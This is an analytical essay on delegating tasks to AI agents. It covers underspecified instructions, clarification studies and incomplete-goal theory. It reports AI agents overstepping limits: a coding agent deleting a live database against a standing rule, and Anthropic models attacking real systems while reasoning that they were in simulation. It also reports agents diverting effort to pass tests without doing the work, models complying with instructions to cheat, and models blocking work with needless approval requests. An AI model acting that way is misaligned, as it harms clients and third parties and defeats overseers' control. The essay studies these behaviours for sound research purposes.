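The estimate rests on favorable assumptions about the questions agents asked. It assumes that the answer would supply everything the instruction lacked, even if the agent asked about only one point, and that the agent would then work as well as if it had started with that information. It also does not count any rules the agent broke before asking.

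*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much models gain by asking questions. It adapted 100 software projects from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had cost the original client at least $4,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 per cent of the projects without talking to the client, 49 per cent after asking questions, and 75 per cent when it received all the requirements at the start. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, were 5, 39 and 71 per cent. Asking questions therefore closed between half and two thirds of the gap between working without talking to the client and having all the requirements from the start.

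A real client might have helped less than the one in this experiment, which was an AI model that knew every requirement. The same model, in a separate role, checked the client's replies before the agent saw them. The agents also couldn't ask about problems they discovered after starting work.

The experiment measured what agents gain from asking, but not whether they would have asked unprompted, because their instructions told them to clarify the requirements first. Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Luna, without such an instruction, and it asked in only 6.8 per cent of the runs with incomplete instructions. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that the model can ask useful questions but usually doesn't unless told to.

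An assistant can ask more questions than another without gaining more from them. Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, who answered only questions about the missing information. On 100 tasks that required a variety of tools, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 more tasks when they could ask. But GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions to achieve this, gaining 0.07 percentage points per question compared with Sonnet's 0.17.

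They also tested whether agents would respond to a hint about how busy the user was. When told that the user was waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average score rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent an error, it asked 124 questions, and its score rose by 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions raised the score by about 0.06 points each, less than half as much as the 124 asked of the busy user. This is consistent with Sonnet being able to tell, at least roughly, which questions mattered most.

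Gain per question is a useful measure of efficiency but a poor guide to when an agent should ask, because it counts every failed task as equally bad.

Answers also helped much less on long office tasks. On the 85 incomplete versions of these tasks, being able to ask raised success by only 4 to 7 percentage points, to between 35 and 40 per cent. An answer helps only if the agent can then do the task, and the same models solved only 54 to 69 per cent of the original versions.

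### Answers to a different question

Research agents search for documents and write long reports with citations, so an incomplete request rarely leads to anything as visible as a deleted folder. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) begins by examining what people leave out, using 203 cases in which three junior researchers reworded a question because they were unhappy with the agent's answer. In 176 of these cases, the final wording added information that was missing from the first. The most common addition was the scope of the question, such as the period or place, followed by precise technical terms and preferences about the answer.

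They then removed the same kinds of information from 886 complete research questions and gave both versions to three agents. A separate AI model graded each answer by how well it covered what the complete question required. Removing all of this information reduced the average grade by 26 to 65 per cent, depending on the agent and the set of questions. Removing the scope or the technical terms usually lowered grades more than removing the preferences.

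The accuracy of the citations didn't fall significantly. One question was about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil removal. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, one agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its grade fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader could check every citation in such a report without discovering that it answered the wrong question.

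Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' responses by whether they asked for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. The last group was the largest in nearly every test. On the vaguest versions of the questions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 per cent of cases, while the two smaller agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in 2 per cent or fewer. The labels are based on the agents' written reasoning and answers, so an agent that noticed a gap without mentioning it would count as not noticing.

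In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, agents that stated an assumption had larger losses than agents that showed no awareness of the gap. Agents are probably more likely to notice a gap when it is serious, and serious gaps lead to worse answers whatever the agent does, so this result doesn't show that stating assumptions makes answers worse. An assumption at the top of the report also lets the reader see that the answer concerns lungs and ask again, but a grade for the first answer can't measure that benefit.

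### Vague words and missing words

The experiments seem to conflict on whether vague details are worse than missing ones. Huang and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, whether it concerned the goal, the context or the constraints. Pu and colleagues found the opposite when they tested Gemini 3 Flash on underspecified office tasks. It succeeded on 29.6 per cent of the tasks when they deleted a detail, but only 19.2 per cent when they replaced the detail with a vague phrase.

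Ambiguity may have two opposing effects. An ambiguous instruction usually contains more information than one that doesn't mention the point, which makes a correct guess more likely. But a vague phrase can also hide the fact that information is missing. An instruction to colour the header cells "to an appropriate color" sounds complete, so an agent picks a colour and moves on. In Huang and colleagues' tasks, the ambiguous versions often left the agent several definite candidates to choose between, while Pu and colleagues' vague phrases gave it almost no information. Words such as "appropriate" and "important" are therefore especially risky for a delegator, because they make the instruction look finished without adding much to it.

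The two groups also appear to disagree about the effect of missing constraints. Agents often failed without them in Pu and colleagues' tests, but carried on and finished in Huang and colleagues' tests. The disagreement is mostly a matter of definition, because Pu and colleagues count thresholds as constraints, while Huang and colleagues mainly mean permissions. Using the wrong threshold makes a report wrong, but an agent can still produce a correct report from files it had no permission to read.

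### The model or the harness?

A delegator chooses a product that combines a model with a harness, and both affect whether it asks for clarification. In Ji and colleagues' results, the model seems to matter more. Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3 per cent of runs in OpenCode and 44.5 per cent in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 per cent in OpenCode.

The harness also affected how often the model asked questions. The small OpenAI model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, but only 10.5 per cent in OpenCode. In OpenCode it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run, without producing a result or asking a question. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness prompts more questions because it gives the model a tool for asking them, but they didn't test this by adding or removing the tool.

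Huang and colleagues found that the rate of asking varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, but nearly all of the variation between harnesses came from one of the four, NullClaw. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6 per cent of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three. Without NullClaw, the rate varied three times as much between models as between harnesses. Most harnesses may therefore make little difference to how often agents ask, though an unusual one can make a large difference.

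No harness was best for every model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised the success rate of DeepSeek's larger V4 model on incomplete instructions by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Good results with complete instructions also did not reliably predict good results with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when the instruction was complete and the lowest when it wasn't. Someone who plans to delegate openly should therefore test their combination of model and harness on instructions as vague as those they normally write.

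Adding a planning stage to the harness doesn't seem to be enough to get agents to meet all of a task's requirements. Liu and colleagues had three models write a plan before starting work. None of them succeeded more often than without a plan, and Kimi K3's success rate fell from 21.9 to 17.2 per cent. The agents often stopped investigating too early, then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task. No person reviewed the plans before the agents carried them out, so this result isn't evidence against plans that a person reads and corrects.

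### How newer models compare

Some of these rates of wrong guesses come from older models and may overstate the problem for newer ones. Ji and colleagues used two small models from 2025, Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, along with DeepSeek-v4. Pu and colleagues tested leading models from late 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Huang and colleagues tested models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3, so their results on missing constraints are less likely to be out of date.

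More recent models do well when someone tells them to ask. In *SWE-Clar*, Li and colleagues tested nine models on the Upwork projects after a round of questions to the client. GPT-6 Astra completed 67 per cent of the projects, Claude Opus 5 completed 63 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 60 per cent. The researchers also quizzed each model on what the client wanted, and GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5 per cent. Depending on the model, the quiz answers were still wrong for 3 to 6 per cent of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

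AI assistants still rarely ask questions without being told to. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. The users left out requirements mainly when they wanted information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent, and no other model in more than 5 per cent. The higher rate for the much older Haiku 4.5 is not directly comparable, because its tasks often presented several obvious candidates to choose between.

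Only 24 per cent of the 609 questions that the models asked in *PersonaCUABench* concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53 per cent concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and the rest concerned no requirement at all. Even when agents asked about a missing requirement, they often failed to meet it. They met it in 10 of 33 such cases on information tasks and in 14 of 20 on tasks that required an action. These numbers are small, but they suggest that some agents get the information and then fail to use it.

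The user's instructions about approval had a much larger effect. On tasks that required an action, when the user had asked to review the work first, agents asked questions in 78 per cent of cases, mostly to get confirmation, compared with 16 per cent when the user had told them to go ahead. Current agents respond well to an explicit request to check with the user, but are much worse at working out for themselves when they should.

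## When the result is reached by means the delegator would reject

In the typical failure of open delegation, the delegate achieves the stated result by damaging something that the delegator values but didn't mention. Suppose an assistant gets the storage bill down to $8,000, as the manager asked, by moving the support team's files to storage that takes a day to open. Because the assistant didn't check with the manager first, customers now wait a day for an answer.

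More careful drafting reduces the problem but can't remove it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals that designers give AI systems with contracts, since in both cases somebody has to turn what they want into terms that another party can act on. Contracts leave things out because drafters make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through every case takes a lot of effort. Instructions to an assistant leave things out for much the same reasons.

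### What happens to the things a goal omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete goal does harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute. The person can't change the world directly and gives a machine a goal that covers only J of the attributes, where J < L. The machine keeps changing the world to raise its score on that goal as far as it can. It is indifferent to whatever the goal omits, unlike Holmström's biased delegate, which does harm because it prefers a different action.

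Their example is a system that recommends content on a website. The company cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers mention only revenue and engagement, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. (These starting values are illustrative and don't come from the paper.) The machine raises revenue and engagement equally, taking the resources equally from diversity and well-being.

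| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score on the stated goal | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the incomplete goal works well, and a company that checked only the early results would be pleased with it. After the third row, the score keeps rising while total value falls. The last step adds about 0.1 to the score and destroys all remaining diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level.

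The turning point depends on what they call sensitivity, which is the value of slightly more of an attribute divided by the resources it uses:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where U is total value. In the example this equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so moving resources to revenue is a good trade. At 5 each, the sensitivities are equal. Beyond that point every transfer takes resources from where they are worth more to where they are worth less, and nothing in the machine's goal registers the loss.

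### Why the loss can grow without limit

In the example, the omitted attributes can't fall below zero, which limits the damage. The main theorem covers worlds where things can get much worse, and it needs two conditions. First, for every level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The argument then goes as follows:

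1. Choose any level of value u, however low. Among the possible states worth at least u, one has the highest score on the stated goal.
2. From that state, lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a stated one.
3. The new state has a higher score. It must be worth less than u, because the state in step 1 had the highest score of all those worth u or more.
4. A machine that pushes its score as high as possible eventually passes the score in step 1, and the world is then worth less than u.

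The argument holds regardless of which attributes the person chose to mention or how the machine searches. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that if the first condition fails, there is some incomplete goal a machine could pursue to the end while total value kept returning to an acceptable level.

The theorem concerns a machine that never stops, but most tasks end. If a manager writes "get the bill to $8,000, then stop," the assistant may finish before the turning point, but it may go past it if told to "cut the bill as far as you can." As long as the company stores files that nobody needs, the assistant can save money without taking anything from anyone. The harmful trades begin only when these easy savings run out.

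A modest target is still no guarantee, because the delegate might choose a harmful plan first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine may wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, the person can at best guarantee no gain, and only by switching the machine off immediately. Their more useful remedies therefore rule out plans that do so much harm for so little gain.

### Three remedies and what they require

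One remedy is for the machine to leave every omitted attribute as it was. If the goal weighs the stated attributes as the person does, any rise in the score is then a real improvement. But this can be very restrictive. In the example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 each takes 98 of the 100 units, so revenue and engagement can't improve. The machine also has to know what to leave alone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult because the list is long and mostly unknown. For example, an assistant told to "change nothing else" could reasonably be unsure whether making a file slower counts as changing it.

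The person can also revise the goal regularly. This requires the machine to be efficient, reducing an omitted attribute only when doing so helps a stated one. At each review, the person names the J attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. Small moves by the machine then increase total value, but only near the current state, so the machine must not change the world much between reviews. In the example, the company could keep revenue and engagement as the goal until all four attributes reached 5, then stop the machine at the best possible total of 20.

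Combining the two gives the strongest guarantee. At each step, the person names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the machine leaves the rest unchanged. In the example, the company could first name revenue and well-being, which would move from 1 and 7 to 5 each, and then engagement and diversity, which would do the same. The total would reach 20 in two steps, with the company naming only two attributes at a time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure leads to the best possible state, assuming that as an attribute grows, further increases become no more valuable and no easier to produce.

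All this requires the person to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including the omitted ones. The model therefore fits a delegator who has forgotten something less well than one who can't write everything down. A manager who never thought about the support team won't add it to the instruction at the next review unless somebody complains. Regular reviews protect such a manager only if they include feedback from the people the work affects, not just the assistant's progress towards $8,000.

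Later work has examined a delegate that gives some weight to what its owner wants. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models companies whose AI agents divide their computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the work it is supposed to measure. If A is the capacity and b the amount diverted, the agent maximises

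m Π(A − b) + f(b),

where Π is the company's profit, m is the share of profit that people expect to keep after a possible economy-wide loss, and f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. Because the agent also values profit, it stops diverting capacity once the next unit would cost it more than it gains.

Market prices strengthen this restraint. When agents across the economy divert capacity, companies need fewer workers, so wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. But if diversion also makes an economy-wide loss more likely, it lowers expected profits without lowering the score on the unauthorised task, so agents have less reason to do useful work. The economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

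Pinter also finds that checking agents more closely doesn't always help. When every company does it, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the benefit. Moving some money from AI capacity to checking can still make people better off. Pinter's estimate that diversion is currently low deserves little weight, because he got the numbers by asking AI models for plausible values.

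### The deletion at PocketOS

In these models, the harm comes from what the goal leaves out. Real incidents can test this explanation, because an investigator can ask whether a fuller instruction would have prevented them. Ji and colleagues treat the loss of PocketOS's database in April 2026 as a case of missing scope, because the instruction didn't confine the agent to the test environment. Other accounts suggest that this explanation is incomplete.

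Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with login credentials in the test environment. It tried to fix it by deleting stored data that turned out to belong to the live system. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote that the project's settings contained explicit safety rules. According to Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database*, the agent reportedly ignored one of these rules, which barred destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission.

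If these reports are right, the instruction left out a boundary between the test and live systems, but it did cover deletion. Even without that rule, the agent should have known better, because nobody had asked it to delete anything and it hadn't established what the data was for.

The reports rest on weak evidence. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed and acted without permission. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this text. A language model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible apology whether or not it matches the cause. The evidence that the safety rules existed is stronger, because Crane could read them in the company's own settings, although he had an interest in blaming his suppliers and had contacted lawyers.

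Railway, which hosted the database, had a reputation to protect but admitted some faults. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent used an access key with far wider permissions than the work required, and that Railway's setup process had made it easy to create such a key. People who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions made by software took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and now applies the same delay to both.

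A key with narrower permissions or a 48-hour delay would have contained the damage regardless of the instruction. Telling the agent to stay in the test environment might also have helped, but the agent had apparently just broken another rule and might have broken this one too.

### Models that attacked real systems during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

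None of the instructions listed the systems the model could attack or limited where it could look. Anthropic studied three of the incidents closely, partly by replaying them from different points with changed information.

| Model | What it did | What it should have taken into account | What made it more likely to stop in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that outside companies' machines installed | Repeated signs that it was on the real internet | An unambiguous statement that the target was real |
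| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's | Its own conclusion that the company was real | Signs that nobody had authorised the attack |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems after its own target shut down | Genuine security certificates and other evidence | Permission to end the task |

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models usually wrote that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had trusted these statements too much. It then attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

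The best evidence for biased reasoning comes from comparing Mythos 5 with copies of itself. When separate copies each saw one piece of evidence from the incident without the history, they judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly drew that conclusion about 1 per cent of the time. In one set of replays, stronger evidence that the target was real led it to write that the target might be real about 88 per cent of the time, up from about 11 per cent, but didn't significantly change how often it went ahead.

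The missing limits still mattered. When Anthropic inserted a message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the message came immediately before its next action. It stopped in 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns since the message, and it never stopped without the message. A limit stated only once, at the start of a run lasting many hours, might therefore have lost much of its effect. But these replays began when the model was already pursuing a harmful plan, and a limit stated at the outset might have led it to choose a different one.

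An instruction can lack permission to fail as well as limits, though delegators tend to think of gaps as missing limits. The research model's target had shut down, so the model had no legitimate way to finish, and its instruction didn't cover that situation. In replays where the instruction let the model end the task without penalty if the environment failed, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. The storage manager gave the assistant this permission by telling it to stop and write if it couldn't reach $8,000 within the limits.

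But wording can't explain why different models behave differently in the same situation. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The false statement about internet access can't explain every such case either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

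Anthropic was judging its own models, and it has commissioned the evaluator METR to investigate independently. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything and extra safeguards apply. But an agent doing routine work can also cause serious damage, as happened at PocketOS.

One way to tell a bad instruction from a bad delegate is to ask what a competent newcomer would have done with the same instruction and evidence. A newcomer might well have slowed down the support team's files, so the manager's instruction was at fault there. A newcomer would not have deleted unidentified data against a standing rule, or attacked a company after concluding that it was real. In those two cases, the underspecified instruction made the harm easier to cause, but it wasn't the main problem.

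### Delegators who would rather not name the means

The delegators discussed so far would have rejected the plan if they had learned of it. Others would welcome a dishonest plan but don't want to ask for one, and an open instruction can let them get it without asking. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which people could earn money by lying.

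Each participant saw ten rolls of a die and received one cent for every point reported, so reporting a 6 each time earned the most. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups delegated the reporting to a simple program, each instructing it in a different way.

| Method | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered each roll | About 95% |
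| Explicit rules | Stated what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants, and those in the last three groups had to delegate. In the second, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Their rates of honesty were very similar to those of the participants who had to delegate in the first experiment. This is reassuring because the people who chose to delegate might have been unusually dishonest, and the first experiment doesn't have that problem.

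The dial probably did encourage cheating, but the figure of 15 per cent may exaggerate the contrast. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so a small nudge towards profit counted against a participant as much as a small lie did. Someone who set the dial at random would have been honest 14 per cent of the time, which is close to the participants' rate. However, participants don't seem to have been careless in general, since three quarters of those who wrote explicit rules gave an honest rule for every number. The main results also hold when Köbis and colleagues compare the reported rolls instead of counting honest people.

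Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. Many people give up dishonest gains because they don't want to seem dishonest to themselves or others. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has put the lie into words, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit has only stated a goal and can tell themselves that the program chose the method.

Two of their results fit this explanation less well. Honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent even when participants had to write explicit rules, which offer little deniability. Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected this drop. Handing over the act itself may make cheating easier, however clear the instruction. They had also predicted that more people would delegate when they could do so by setting a goal or picking training data, but about half delegated whatever the method. People seem to have used deniability when they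 had it, but not to have delegated in order to get it.

### Asking for dishonesty in words

People rarely use a dial to instruct an AI assistant, so the experiments with written instructions are closer to ordinary delegation. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for both a human and an AI to report the die rolls. The writers classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules. Independent readers put the share at 40 per cent, which suggests that some writers hinted at more cheating than they admitted.

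Both figures are well below the 85 per cent who cheated with the dial. Instructions in ordinary language can be as vague as a dial setting, but most people's weren't here. The experiments therefore show that some ways of setting a goal make it easy to request dishonesty, but not that every open instruction does. There was also no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people asked machines to cheat only slightly more, intending them to declare 82.9 per cent of the income, compared with 85.0 per cent for humans.

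The delegates differed much more. Across the two experiments, humans carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. AI models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instruction reduced the models' compliance the most, while general reminders about fairness had less effect on most of the models.

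The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to what current assistants would do. The results for the dial and the other methods don't depend on these models, because participants in those experiments instructed simple programs.

A delegator can also get a dishonest plan without giving any instruction, by choosing a delegate likely to produce one. In a further experiment, people chose a human or machine delegate based on its past reports. They preferred dishonest delegates, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A manager who hires the assistant that has cut other companies' bills the most, without asking how, could be doing the same thing.

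### Who answers for a plan the delegator never saw

Suppose the assistant reaches $8,000 by deleting a client's files, and the client loses a month's work. The manager never saw the plan. The client will want to know who pays and the company will want to know who was to blame, and these can be different people.

Norman and Reed's logic of delegation incorporates the old maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. Under that maxim, the manager's side is responsible for everything done in pursuit of the task. That side chose to delegate, picked the assistant and keeps the savings. The client had no say, so it seems unfair to leave the client with the loss just because the manager didn't foresee it.

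The manager may have forbidden the deletion, as Crane apparently had, but an employer can be liable without having done wrong. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees do in the course of their work, even by methods the employer had prohibited. This rule doesn't transfer neatly to an AI assistant, which is not legally an employee. The client would more likely rely on its contract with the company, or argue that the company had been careless.

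On a narrower view, delegators are responsible only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. This is a better standard for blame because it concerns the decisions the delegator made, such as which assistant to use, what access to give it, what to forbid and who would check its work. A manager who gave the assistant permission to delete files permanently when it only needed to compress them made a mistake, even if the manager had no idea which files it would delete.

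Critics can reply that this view rewards ignorance. The less a delegator asks about the plan, the less they can foresee, and the experiments with the dial suggest that some people would take advantage of this. The legal doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses the problem by allowing a court to treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as having known it. The doctrine applies to a manager who suspected that the savings came from something improper and decided not to look, but a court could only find carelessness in a manager who never thought about it.

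Some philosophers worry that with AI there may be nobody to blame, a problem known as the "responsibility gap". The manager didn't choose the plan, the developer couldn't predict it, and it makes little sense to blame the software. A human assistant who carries out a dishonest plan can be blamed for it, which gives them a reason to refuse. Replacing the assistant with AI removes a person who might have refused and who could be held responsible for not refusing.

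The gap is narrower than it first appears. Even if nobody chose the deletion, people chose to give the assistant access, skip the backup and let it work unsupervised, and they can answer for those choices. Where everyone took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame, but somebody still has to bear the loss. It makes more sense for the company that gained from the delegation to bear it than for the client to.

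Suppliers can be responsible too. Köbis and colleagues cite two American cases from 2024. The Justice Department sued RealPage, which sold landlords pricing software with the promise of "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The Federal Trade Commission acted against Rytr, whose software turned vague requests for customer reviews into detailed false claims, though the commission set its order aside a year later. A landlord who asks such software for higher rents doesn't have to say how to get them, because the supplier has built the method into the software.

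Suppliers reply that they can't see each customer's circumstances, and that customers will take less care if someone else pays for their mistakes. Both points have some force, so it seems reasonable to divide responsibility by who could have prevented the harm most easily. For example, a hosting company can delay every deletion by 48 hours, but only the manager can tell the assistant about a promise to a client.

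How much blame the manager deserves depends on why the instruction didn't protect the client's files. The manager may have forbidden the deletion and been ignored by the assistant, may have forgotten about the client, or may have avoided asking for a plan for fear of having to refuse part of it. The manager is far more to blame in the last case than in the first, though the client's loss is the same. With a human assistant, these cases can be hard to tell apart afterwards. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence. A saved instruction would at least show whether the manager had banned deletion or asked to see the plan.

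## When the instruction fixes too much

A manager who lost a client's files because a delegate followed a plan nobody else had seen may write the next plan in full. Closed delegation prevents that kind of surprise, but it limits the delegate to what the manager knew when writing the instruction. If the manager made a mistake or conditions change, the delegate can carry out every step correctly and still do harm.

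### When following the plan is the problem

Even a fully closed instruction is safer with a reason attached. Suppose that on Monday the manager tells the assistant to delete three named backup folders on Friday. On Wednesday the live database becomes corrupted, and one of the folders now contains the only good copy. An assistant that knows only the steps has no reason to connect the corruption with the deletion. If the manager had added "because newer backups have replaced them", the assistant could have checked whether that was still true.

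A delegate may also notice the mistake and go ahead anyway. In June 1893 Vice-Admiral George Tryon, who commanded Britain's Mediterranean fleet, ordered two parallel columns of warships to turn towards each other. The columns were about 1,100 metres apart, but the ships needed nearly 1,500 metres to turn safely. Rear-Admiral Albert Markham, who led the column opposite Tryon's, saw the danger and hesitated. When Tryon signalled to ask what he was waiting for, Markham convinced himself that Tryon had a way to avoid a collision, and obeyed. His ship rammed Tryon's flagship, HMS Victoria, which sank, killing 358 people, including Tryon.

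Any delegate who receives only steps may reason as Markham did. The delegate can't tell a mistake from an odd order with a good reason behind it, and the more it respects the delegator, the more likely a good reason seems. Delegators can reduce this risk by explaining what each dangerous step is for and asking the delegate to object if the step would defeat that purpose.

Detailed rules can also bring work to a halt. In a work-to-rule, employees protest by obeying every rule so strictly that little gets done. British railway workers did this in 1972, and the Court of Appeal held that they were breaking their contracts. Lord Denning, one of the judges, observed that the railway ran safely and efficiently when staff read the rule book reasonably, and stopped only when they didn't, for example when a driver took too long to examine the engine. The rule book had therefore always relied on staff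 to judge details it didn't specify, such as how long an inspection should take.

Software can stall in a similar way without a grievance. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that unclear or conflicting guidance in a file of standing instructions may make the model pause and block work early. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that repeating rules such as "ask first" can make the model request approval for safe, expected actions.

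Finally, specifying a task can cost more than the task is worth. If the manager needs a minute to decide what should happen to each of 300 old folders, listing the decisions takes five hours, which costs $400 at $80 an hour. That isn't worthwhile if clearing the folders would save $300. Writing general rules is quicker, but covering every case in advance soon becomes impractical. If the right action depends on ten yes-or-no facts about a folder, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations. The manager may do better to state a principle, do the job personally or leave the folders where they are.

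### How many instructions a model can follow

AI models miss instructions when there are many, even though they don't get bored or resentful. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report containing up to 500 given words. The best of 20 models included only 68 per cent of the words when given all 500.

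Newer models do far better. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a repeat of the test on 2026 models by Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Some models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list to find their limits. GPT-5.5 included 99 per cent of the words in nearly every test up to 5,000 words, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed almost half at 2,000. Arize concludes that prompts can now be extremely detailed, but acknowledges that including words is only a proxy for following instructions in general.

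In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between one and twelve rules for a short text, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a ban on a certain letter. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven rules it followed all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the other models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

One reason for the difference is that a model has to include a word only once, but has to keep track of a word count throughout the text. The other is that Arize counted the share of rules the model followed, while Vasileva also checked whether it followed every one. If a model follows each rule with probability p and its failures are independent, it follows all n rules with probability pⁿ.

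| Chance of following each rule | All of 7 rules | All of 20 rules | All of 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 12% | 0.02% |
| 99% | 93% | 82% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 92% |

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, with between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, no model followed them all in any answer, whatever the format of the list. This is less alarming than it seems, because a model that followed each rule 95 per cent of the time would still follow all 80 only about once in 60 attempts. A 95 per cent rate would be good enough if the rules were preferences about style, but not if one of them protected the auditors' folders.

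Each extra rule can also make a delegate less likely to follow the others. In Vasileva's tests, each added rule reduced the average chance of following any single rule to about 92 per cent of its previous level. Some of the scores behind that average look suspicious. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed 22.4 per cent of the individual rules and passed 22.4 per cent of the complete tests, so it must nearly always have followed either all the rules in a test or none. That suggests a problem with the form of its answers rather than with particular rules. GPT-5.5's scores don't have this pattern.

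A delegate may follow prohibitions more reliably than other rules. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) reviews an experiment by Mittal in which models had to meet requirements on the form of an answer while solving a harder problem. Compliance fell most for requirements that applied at the end of the answer and hardly fell for prohibitions. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90 and 100 per cent.

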